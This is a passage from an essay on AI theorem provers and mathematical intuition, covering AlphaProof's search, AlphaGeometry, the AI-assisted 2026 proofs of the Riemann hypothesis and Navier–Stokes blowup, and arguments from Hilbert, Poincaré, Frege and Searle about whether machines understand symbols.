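For induction, the bonus is 0.30 × 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.24. The network initially rated simplifying as twice as promising, but eleven tries of it have gone badly, so the search now chooses induction. It then follows the same rule in the states below until it reaches a new one. The network estimates how good this new state is, and the search includes the estimate in the average for every tactic that led there.

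Suppose this try continues with a poor second step and the estimate is 0. Induction's average falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and its total falls to about 0.61. Treating even and odd numbers separately now has the higher total, about 0.66, so the search tries that next. It will return to induction if low estimates bring that total below induction's.

AlphaProof uses a version of this rule adapted to proofs. A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof by induction needs both a base case and an inductive step. When a proof splits into parts like this, AlphaProof judges the split by its harder part.

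This combination resembles Stuart Dreyfus's account of how a chess master deliberates. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote a passage in which the master "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by working through sequences of moves and then judging the resulting positions intuitively. The combination also fills the gap the Dreyfus brothers found in Simon's theory, because when several patterns suggest different steps, the search tries them out to determine which one to follow.

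### How much the learned part contributes

The developers of AlphaGeometry, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, could measure what trained judgement adds by running it with and without its neural network. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* describes the system's two parts. A deduction engine mechanically derives everything it can about a figure. When it gets stuck, the neural network, a language model, suggests an addition to the figure, such as a new point, and the engine starts again.

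For example, suppose two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. We can add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. The theorem does not mention D, and the engine can't use deduction to choose it from the endless points that could be added.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) trained the language model on artificial examples. They generated random figures, had the engine deduce facts about them, and looked for facts whose proofs needed a point that the fact did not mention. The model learned to supply the missing points without seeing any human proofs.

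They then tested the system on 30 problems from past Olympiads. The engine solved 14 on its own, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. According to *AlphaGeometry, a system that nears expert proficiency in proving complex geometry theorems*, the best earlier program had solved 10, and the average human gold medallist solved 25.9.

The comparison between 18 and 25 is more informative because both systems add points to the diagram. It suggests that learned judgement solved seven more problems than hand-written rules did, but the size of that gap depends on how good the hand-written methods are. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the deduction engine's methods with an algebraic technique from the 1970s and solved 21 of the same problems, with no neural network and at most five minutes per problem on a laptop. So trained judgement did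 help, but less of the result depended on it than the first comparison suggested.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry's successor surpassed the average gold medallist. Part of the improvement over AlphaGeometry came from people, who extended the system's language to express problems about moving objects and about linear equations between angles or distances.

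Together, AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as the level of a silver medallist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand (Boulay, Moulin and Chai, *Alphaproof and the IMO*). When its ordinary search failed on a problem, AlphaProof generated many variations of it and trained on them, which adjusted its network to that problem. This took up to three days for the hardest, while human contestants had four and a half hours for three problems.

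Provers of 2026 rely less on a fixed search formula. In the system of Ganguly and colleagues, a single general language model suggests ideas, evaluates their progress and plans the search. It can also write down reasons for its choices, whereas AlphaProof's network only produces tactics and a number. Such a system is more flexible, but the contribution of trained judgement is harder to measure, because removing the model leaves no search to compare it with.

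The checker can also be a person. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu worked with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open question about whether a widely used method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT's proofs kept being wrong but contained useful steps. Ryu kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about twelve hours of work, and the full result a few days later. ChatGPT suggested the promising ideas, which Poincaré had thought only a person could select, and Ryu verified them.

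### Interesting theorems and new concepts

If intuition is fast judgement learned from many examples, which the judge may be unable to explain, then AlphaProof's network has it. Some people will think this definition leaves out too much. A network could also do well by remembering proofs it has seen, so separate tests are needed to check for that. Two other objections concern things that mathematicians' intuition can do but a prover's supposedly can't.

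Pantsar (2024) observes in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* that a traditional theorem-proving program might print a million theorems of which only a few would interest anyone. The program can't pick these out, and writing rules for doing so would be hopeless. A theorem's interest depends on its beauty and the insight it gives, but also on its history and uses, so nobody could explain the importance of Fermat's Last Theorem from the formula alone.

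Pantsar directs this objection at programs that follow hand-written rules, and thinks a neural network might learn to recognise interesting theorems from examples. But he worries that there are too few examples. One can generate hundreds of millions of equations for training, but not that many theorems that mathematicians care about. This is less of a problem for language models, which learn both from theorems and from what mathematicians write about them, including introductions to papers, which usually explain why the result matters.

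A prover that has been given a theorem has to identify which intermediate results will help to prove it, and a dull result may help a great deal. It does not have to judge whether the theorem is interesting. So the objection shows that AlphaProof lacks part of a mathematician's judgement, but not that it lacks the part that guides a proof.

In a case reported by Quanta Magazine, an AI system found mathematical examples and people recognised what was interesting about them. Five mathematicians were studying the different orders in which one can arrange a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of arrangements that maximised a measure of how complicated the arrangements between them are. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, produced about 50 lines of code for finding such pairs. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about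 five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the mathematicians worked out why, they found that the arrangements in between formed an enormous higher-dimensional cube, which nobody had asked for or expected.

The other objection is that provers do not create concepts. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) distinguishes two ways a concept can help a search. An implicit concept changes which available moves one tries first, as AlphaGo's network does in Go. An explicit concept adds a new move. He argues that chess and Go need only implicit concepts, but that hard mathematical problems regularly need explicit ones.

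One of Asvin G.'s examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements doesn't help much, because each failure rules out only that arrangement. But if we colour the squares in the usual way, every domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. He says that getting better at choosing where to put dominoes would never lead to this idea.

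That is true if the only moves are placing dominoes, but Lean's language is much richer. A square's colour depends only on whether its row number plus its column number is even, and a prover can write that down at any time. It can also introduce a new definition. In principle, one could then replace the new term with its definition everywhere and get a longer proof without it. So a prover in Lean has the move available, but must find it among infinitely many others. Choosing a good definition is another case of search guidance, though a very hard one, because the best definition may resemble nothing in the training examples.

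Asvin G. also argues that the concepts of current systems stay fixed while they work on a single problem. This is not quite right about AlphaProof, whose network changes when it practises on variations of a hard problem, though what it learns this way remains implicit. A language model's connections usually stay fixed while it reasons, but it can write down a new definition and use it from then on, much as a person does on paper.

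The objection is stronger as a criticism of how provers learn. A good concept is useful for many problems, and other people can build on it. Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each landmass in Königsberg to show that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once, and the same idea now helps with other networks. AlphaProof's training rewards a short proof of the current theorem, so a definition that saves two steps in that proof counts for more than one that would start a new field. A different score could reward definitions that help in many later proofs. In the work with AlphaEvolve, the short program contained the pattern, but the mathematicians had to work out that the pattern was a cube before anyone could use the idea elsewhere.

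## Where the ideas came from in two proofs of 2026

The AI's contribution is harder to separate from the mathematicians' in the two most famous AI-assisted proofs of 2026 than in the work on decks of cards, where AlphaEvolve's part is easy to identify. In one, a mathematician worked closely with Anthropic's model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. In the other, OpenAI ran thousands of copies of a model on the equations of fluid flow.

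### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers get rarer further up the number line. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so we can estimate the number of primes up to *x* by adding up these proportions. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. Up to a trillion, the estimate is off by about 38,000 out of nearly 38 billion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is a thousand in the first case and a million in the second. Maier describes this as the best possible control over how far the count can differ from its expected value.

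Riemann's own statement concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It is easy to show that −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero's real part is 1/2, its wave grows roughly like √*x*. If it were 3/4, the wave would grow roughly like *x*^(3/4). When *x* is a trillion, that is a billion instead of a million. The zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, so a proof only has to rule out those with a real part greater than 1/2. Evans (2025), in *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems*, quotes Riemann as saying he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts".

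### An analogy with a solved problem

Mathematicians settled an easier version of the hypothesis in the 1940s, and the new proof grew out of it. The easier version concerns equations in which one keeps only remainders after division by a prime *q*. For example, *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has about *q* solutions, and this version implies that the number differs from *q* by at most 2√*q* (for every prime except 2 and 31, where the equation behaves differently). For *q* = 5 there are 8 solutions, a difference of 3, and 2√5 is about 4.5.

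In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such bounds, by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3, because the factor *x* − 3 occurs twice. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. So if it has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each of *N* solutions, *N* is at most *D*/*m*.

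Raising the multiplicity *m* improves the bound but requires a polynomial of higher degree. Ignoring constant factors, the bound exceeds the expected number by about *q*/*m* + *m*. If *q* is 10,000, this is 1,010 for *m* = 10, 200 for *m* = 100, and 1,010 again for *m* = 1,000. The best choice of *m* is around √*q*, which makes the error around √*q* as well.

This method does not carry over directly to ordinary prime numbers, because whole numbers have no derivative. To tell that a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 2, one checks that its derivative is also zero there.

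### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's. He says he was combining two ideas that both already worked in a toy setting (a simplified problem), and then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". By this account, he chose the analogy and where to look.

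One starting point came from another machine. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a Stepanov-style determinant that OpenAI had announced, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Alpöge recalls that he immediately recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. This is a good example of what Simon meant by intuition, since Alpöge needed years of number theory to see a familiar argument in an unfamiliar paper. Once he saw that the multiplicity was missing, he began to look for a similar determinant that would supply it and consist of automorphic forms, which are functions with an exceptional amount of symmetry.

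Claude's best-known contribution concerns theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another. In the new argument, each lift takes the place of one more unit of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us" to consider chains of lifts, so he doesn't credit that step to either of them alone. But he credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is about √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*. If *X* is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

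Alpöge expects this to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but adds, "what else could it be?" A possible answer comes from Stepanov's method, where the best multiplicity is also about the square root of the quantity in question. Someone who already had the analogy might have guessed the length from it. Taking the guess seriously would still have been a large step, because few people would expect to keep control of a thousand successive constructions.

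*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three parts. One part uses the chains of lifts to prove an upper limit only slightly above √*x* for certain sums over primes. Another shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push such a sum past the limit. The symmetry of the zeros then rules out real parts below 1/2. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit, so Claude's suggestion belongs to the hardest part of the proof.

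Claude also did most of the technical work there. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof uses, and that he released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. In a footnote he mentions parts where "my vague intuition worked out due to Claude's technical mastery". He says he is less familiar with those parts now, and that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense".

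These admissions are informative because they are unflattering. If Alpöge did not know the field well, his own trained recognition cannot have chosen every step, so Claude must have supplied some of the search guidance. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts it with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

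Claude's failed attempt on the hypothesis in August doesn't show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed to the later attempt. OpenAI's determinant appeared between the two attempts, and Claude itself may have improved.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The main ideas are hard to find in the code itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. The code also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Rubinstein compiled every file and ran each one through Lean's kernel again, and a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

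Alpöge could have published a written version, but Torres says it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge says it began by pointing out that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

He also wrote, "My intuition insists it will be massively simplified, likely immediately." This is an unusually clear case of a mathematical hunch recorded before anyone could test it. Five days later, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Another version, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein checked the shorter version with six different kernels, and all of them accepted it.

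So the hunch was right about the length of the code, but less clearly right about the argument, because Sernau's version rewrites the original proof instead of replacing it with a simpler one. Much of the reduction may have come from deleting repetition and remarks like the one about 1/2.

People are also trying to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. The Lean proof does not have these gaps. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

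### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. A famous problem is whether a fluid that obeys them and starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that it can. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards and becomes long and thin, "like spaghetti". Its speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite.

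Because the problem allows an outside force, it becomes a search for a suitable flow. One can choose almost any flow and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, the force normally does too. In the solution, very large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force needed is smooth.

This approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that they saw how one might make the equations break down using only the force, a part of the problem that others had often overlooked. They worked by hand, on simpler equations and with forces that were not smooth. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then took up their approach, using language models. On 15 August, they obtained a breakdown with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster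 credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not a language model, with the basic idea. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems listed in 2000. Its researchers gave the open problems on the list to groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can run programs and send each other messages. Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and the other two ask for a proof that it can break down. The researchers gave these alternatives to separate groups.

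The researchers also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a breakdown that needed no outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI system to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the process.

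No person seems to have picked the individual steps of the Navier–Stokes proof. The researchers chose the problems, decided how to divide the effort and arranged for the groups to share ideas. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert was involved in the mathematics throughout. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore better evidence that machines can guide the details of their own search.

The source of the overall strategy is harder to identify. Gamburd described it as "assembled by the machine, from a human program". Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at the smooth-force approach within days. But two of the four official versions of the problem already allow such a force, and OpenAI gave them to its agents directly. That explains why the agents considered a force, but not how they found the right flow.

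The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release. But Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products, and the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from this use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

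The written proof has 166 pages, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Soon after the announcement, Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read all the pages. If Bastounis and colleagues are right that the two versions don't match, the main idea in the written proof may not be the one that the checker accepted.

### Gowers's test

A month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by an example or a counterexample, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* adds a second category, existing techniques that experts on a problem did not know or had not thought of using.

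Gowers did not think the logical form of these problems explained the pattern. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. One can rephrase this as the claim that there is a number *N* beyond which three primes are always enough, but nobody would say Vinogradov had found an example of an *N*. Besides, anyone trying to prove a general theorem also has to find things, such as a stronger claim that suits induction or an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion.

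Gowers pointed out that the models know a great deal of mathematics and work so fast that they can make many failed attempts. These advantages help when finding an example means trying standard ones one by one, or picking an object at random and showing that it probably has the right property. They help less when one makes a guess, works out why it failed and improves it, because this requires judging whether the approach is making progress.

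Gowers called this judgement "nose". A mathematician with a good nose can prune a search tree that is too large for any computer to explore. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had brought no obvious progress. Gowers thought models might be slow to acquire a nose because published proofs omit the dead ends that came before them, and because a model that can run a huge search gains little from pruning. But he also thought they might well acquire one within a year or two, and suggested penalising them in training for exploring too many dead ends.

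Gowers also proposed a test for whether models have reached human level on a much wider range of problems. They should prove theorems by methods that are hard to find by accident, and that are new and surprising "but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". His example of such surprise is a 2016 upper bound on the size of cap sets, the sets with no three points in a line that FunSearch later looked for. In an *n*-dimensional grid of 3ⁿ points, earlier upper bounds were lower than 3ⁿ only by a factor of roughly a power of *n*, whereas the new one replaced the 3 with about 2.76. The method was nothing like what Gowers had thought of trying, and many people then found other uses for it.

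The Navier–Stokes proof fits the description Gowers gave in August quite well. It produces an example of a flow that breaks down, and it took an enormous amount of computing and many parallel attempts. It is unclear whether it passes the test. If the general approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, much of what is surprising about it is theirs. The agents could still pass the test because of how they made the force smooth in the presence of friction, if readers come to find that step natural. Gamburd thinks nobody has yet applied this test to the 166-page proof.

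The Riemann hypothesis fits the description less well, since it is a general claim and its proof gives no counterexample. Wide knowledge may still explain where the proof's ideas came from. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five Lean proofs, two found with AI help and three by humans. The Riemann proof had steps in the most fields (12) and the highest proportion of links between steps in different fields (29%). Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess.

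This comparison goes beyond the evidence. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used an automatic method that sorted the steps mainly by the names of files and results, and there were only five proofs. More importantly, a finished proof shows which fields it drew on, but not how many other paths the prover tried. A proof that connects 12 fields could come from a mathematician with an excellent sense of which paths to try, after very few failures, or from a poor searcher after millions.

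The Riemann proof has perhaps passed half of Gowers's own test. Chaining √*X* theta lifts surprised an expert who had been working on the problem, and it is hard to see how anyone would stumble on the idea by accident. Alpöge's question "what else could it be?" suggests that it already seems natural to him. But other mathematicians also have to find it natural, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that the announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even a clear pass would be a success for Alpöge and Claude together, because Alpöge supplied the analogy that makes the length of the chain seem natural.

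Gowers admits that his test has a weakness, since a model may have found its surprising idea in the literature. Gamburd describes a stricter test, proposed by Peter Sarnak, which would give a prover a famous conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's but no outside data or theory, and ask whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail. We can't tell from either of the 2026 proofs whether he is right, because both systems had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics. But human mathematicians also rely on the literature, so failing Sarnak's test would not show that a prover lacks the intuition they have.

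### What the people involved could not observe

Most of what is known about where these ideas came from depends on the people who took part, who are good witnesses to some things. Alpöge knows which analogy he had in mind and which suggestions surprised him, and OpenAI's researchers know what they asked the agents to do. They all worked for companies with an interest in impressive results, but Alpöge's account includes much that does not help him, and OpenAI's describes several human decisions.

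Neither account records failures. Alpöge says that Claude left him in awe tens of times, but not how many of its suggestions failed. Hadamard complained of the same gap in the survey of mathematicians. If thirty of Claude's ideas were brilliant, Alpöge would have felt the same awe whether it had proposed a thousand or forty. But with a thousand proposals, a person with good judgment may have done much of the choosing, whereas with forty, Claude itself was good at judging which ideas were promising.

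He also could not observe how Claude arrived at √*X*. It may have extended the analogy with Stepanov, calculated which length would balance the errors, or tried several lengths and kept the one that worked. If intuition means fast judgement from training, only some of these routes would count. Claude put together the rough timeline in the announcement afterwards, so that timeline is not an independent record of who thought of what.

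Alpöge may believe that Claude needed his direction, or that another mathematician could have provided it, but he saw only one attempt, so his testimony cannot establish either. The saved conversations would show who first proposed each idea and how many ideas failed. To measure what his guidance added, someone would have to give the same version of Claude the same published mathematics, including OpenAI's October papers, and let it work on the hypothesis without him. This test would not work with a version trained on the published proof.

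## Manipulating symbols and knowing what they mean

Even if the saved conversations showed that Claude had found every idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a sceptic could object that Claude did not know what those ideas were about. On this view, the machine only changes strings of signs according to their shape, and only a person can know that the signs stand for primes or zeros. Mathematicians developed this way of working long before there were computers, to protect their proofs from intuition.

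### Points, lines and beer glasses

In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), Hilbert gave axioms for Euclid's geometry that do not depend on what points and lines look like. According to his student Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert remarked that one must be able to say "table, chair, beer glass" instead of "point, line, plane".

One of the axioms is, in effect, that exactly one line passes through any two different points. Two different lines therefore have at most one point in common, because if they shared two, both lines would pass through the same pair of points. The proof doesn't require lines to be straight or points to be small. Suppose a club forms committees so that any two members sit together on exactly one committee. If we call the members "points" and the committees "lines", the axiom is true, so two different committees have at most one member in common.

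On this view, the terms still have a kind of meaning. Fontanella (2019) notes that Hilbert and Poincaré both regarded the axioms of geometry as disguised definitions that fix what "point" and "line" mean. Frege objected in a letter to Hilbert that these definitions did not let him decide whether his pocket watch was a point. Hilbert could accept this because his axioms describe how the members of a system are related, not what each is like on its own.

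The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, explains why this approach appealed to mathematicians. By 1900 they had seen geometries that broke Euclid's rules, curves that defied intuition and paradoxes about infinite sets. Venkatesh compares the result to an anxiety attack. Mathematicians responded by trying to mechanise their subject, replacing the objects they used to picture with written signs and rules for manipulating them.

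But they did not want to lose the pictures altogether. The American mathematician Edward Huntington wrote + and < inside circles in one of his systems. The circles reminded readers to assume nothing about the signs beyond the axioms, while the familiar signs inside helped them find a useful interpretation "with the least mental effort". Huntington also pointed out that the axioms allow only one answer to the question of what *a*(*b* ∨ *c*) equals, but do not lead anyone to ask it.

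Computers later removed another concession to human readers. In 1965 John Robinson observed that people had always kept each step of a deduction small enough to grasp in a single act of thought, and that a machine did not need this limit. Venkatesh shows the first three lines of a roughly thirty-line proof that McCune found with a program called OTTER, and challenges readers to work out how to get from each line to the next.

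### Poincaré's theorem machine

Poincaré reviewed Hilbert's book in 1902, and the review appeared in English as *Poincaré's Review of Hilbert's "Foundations of Geometry"* (1903). As Gamburd recounts, Poincaré imagined giving the axioms to a reasoning machine like William Stanley Jevons's "logical piano", a keyboard device that drew conclusions from premises, and getting all of geometry out. He thought this would be "deadly" for teaching and "desiccating" for research, but also the only way to tell whether people were using an axiom without noticing. A machine cannot rely on an unstated axiom, because it has no intuition to fill the gap.

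Euclid's first proposition has a gap of this kind. To construct an equilateral triangle on a line AB, Euclid draws one circle around A that passes through B and another around B that passes through A. The third corner is where the circles cross. Any drawing shows them crossing, but Euclid has no axiom that guarantees it. Suppose A is (0, 0), B is (1, 0), and the plane contains only points whose coordinates are ratios of whole numbers. The circles would have to cross at a height of √3/2, which is not such a ratio, so they would pass through each other without sharing a point. A person looking at the drawing could easily miss the gap, but a machine working from Euclid's axioms would be unable to prove that the circles cross.

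In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré criticised the view that, to prove a theorem, "it is neither necessary nor even advantageous to know what it means". On that view, he wrote, one could put assumptions into a machine at one end and collect theorems at the other, as in the legendary Chicago machine that turned live pigs into hams and sausages.

Poincaré accepted the machine as a check, but he thought checking was only part of mathematics. In MacTutor's *Poincaré on intuition in mathematics*, he accepts that intuition cannot give rigour or even certainty. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, he compares the rules of logic to the rules for moving chess pieces, which do not amount to the art of playing chess. The rules leave out choosing which steps to take, which he thought no machine could do. In the review, he also criticised Hilbert for deriving everything from the axioms without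 asking where in human psychology the axioms came from.

Poincaré's machine describes Lean's kernel well, but an AI prover also contains a network that chooses the proof steps. The sceptic's remaining objection is that the network, like the kernel, may not know what those steps mean.

### Frege and the game of signs

Some mathematicians described even arithmetic as a game. Johannes Thomae, Frege's colleague in Jena, compared its signs to chess pieces, which have no content except the rules for moving them. Frege replied in the second volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903). A chess position is neither true nor false, and it implies nothing about the world outside the game. If 7 + 5 = 12 were only a permitted arrangement of signs, it would give us no reason to expect twelve plates when we put five with seven. Frege argued that arithmetic is a science and not a game because it can be applied,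 and that we can apply an equation only because it expresses a thought.

Thomae could answer that people chose the rules of arithmetic so that they would work for plates. That is true, but he would largely be conceding Frege's point, because people had to know what the signs were for to choose the rules well.

Frege had published a formal language of his own, *Begriffsschrift*, in 1879, partly to stop intuition from slipping into proofs unnoticed. The rules in such a language mention only the shapes of signs, but they are good rules because, given what the signs mean, true premises always lead to true conclusions. Someone can follow the rules correctly without knowing why they are good, and the result will still apply to plates. So Frege's argument shows that somebody has to connect the signs with numbers, but that person need not be the prover. For the Riemann hypothesis, people made that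 connection when they wrote and read the formal statement.

### A prover in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle used a similar idea to argue about minds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them.

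In a version of the story adapted to proofs, a person who knows no mathematics receives a page of Lean code stating that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The instructions are the complete program of an AI prover, including the strength of every connection in its network. The person doesn't need to know what multiplication is, because tables show which marks to write after which. If the network has ten billion connections, producing each short piece of text takes around 20 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 600 years at one operation a second. Eventually the person writes down a proof by induction, which Lean accepts, but the person has no idea that it is about odd numbers.

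The argument has three premises:

1. A program works on signs by their shape alone.
2. The person in the room carries out the entire program without understanding the theorem or the proof.
3. If carrying out the program does not make the person understand, it does not make a computer understand either, because the computer has nothing relevant that the person lacks.

By Searle's argument, running a prover's program is not enough for understanding mathematics. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He thought that a brain's causal powers produce understanding and that a program alone does not.

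In the story, the room produces a valid proof, so anyone who accepts the argument must accept that a prover can find a proof without understanding it in Searle's sense. The argument can therefore support the claim that a machine deserves no credit for its proof, but it counts against the claim that finding a proof requires understanding.

The most common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands, just as a mathematician understands induction though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the program and do all the work in their head. The person would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still understand nothing.

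I don't think this answer succeeds. The person may have no idea what the first ten odd numbers add up to when we ask in English, but will answer 100 when we put the same question through the memorised program. The person now has two largely separate sets of abilities, and their ignorance when using one does not settle whether the other involves understanding.

The story also relies on our impression that nothing in the room could understand, but the work is so slow that this impression is unreliable. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990 by imagining a person who waves a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, which are what light consists of, but the room stays dark because the person waves it far too slowly. Searle replied that physics explains how such waves produce light, whereas nothing explains how signs could produce understanding.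 That is fair, but the lack of a known explanation doesn't prove that none exists. These objections weaken Searle's argument without showing that the system understands. To show that, one would need an account of what gives signs their meaning.

### Meaning from use and from contact

On one account, the meaning of a sign lies in how people use it to draw inferences. To understand "and" is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either of them from "A and B". To understand "prime" is, among other things, to be ready to infer from "*p* is prime and divides *ab*" that *p* divides *a* or *b*. A good prover makes such inferences reliably, so on this account it understands at least part of what "prime" means.

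Not every set of rules gives a sign a meaning. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose rules let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Any statement then follows from any other. Defenders of the view that rules give signs their meaning answer that a sign's rules must fit together, so that we cannot infer more from a statement than we needed to establish it. The rules for "and" pass this test.

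The account of meaning as use has more difficulty explaining why a proof checker does not understand "prime", since the checker allows exactly the right inferences. A defender can say that use includes much more than allowing correct inferences, such as giving examples, choosing the inference that matters, noticing that a formal statement looks wrong, and applying a result to physical objects such as plates. General language models can do all of these to some extent. AlphaProof's network can choose inferences but does little else on the list. If understanding consists of these abilities, it comes in degrees, and Searle's yes-or-no question about whether the room understands is too simple.

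Inferences may also fail to settle what "number" refers to. In the 1930s the logician Thoralf Skolem proved that every truth about whole numbers that one can state in a standard formal language of arithmetic also holds in a system with additional "numbers", each larger than every ordinary whole number. The inferences one can make in that language are therefore equally correct for both systems. But people face this problem as much as machines do, and the same is true of the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, whose training fitted more than one rule.

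Perhaps people mean the ordinary numbers because they have had contact with things in the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar signs. Harnad's remedy was to connect some words to the world through the senses and build others from them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

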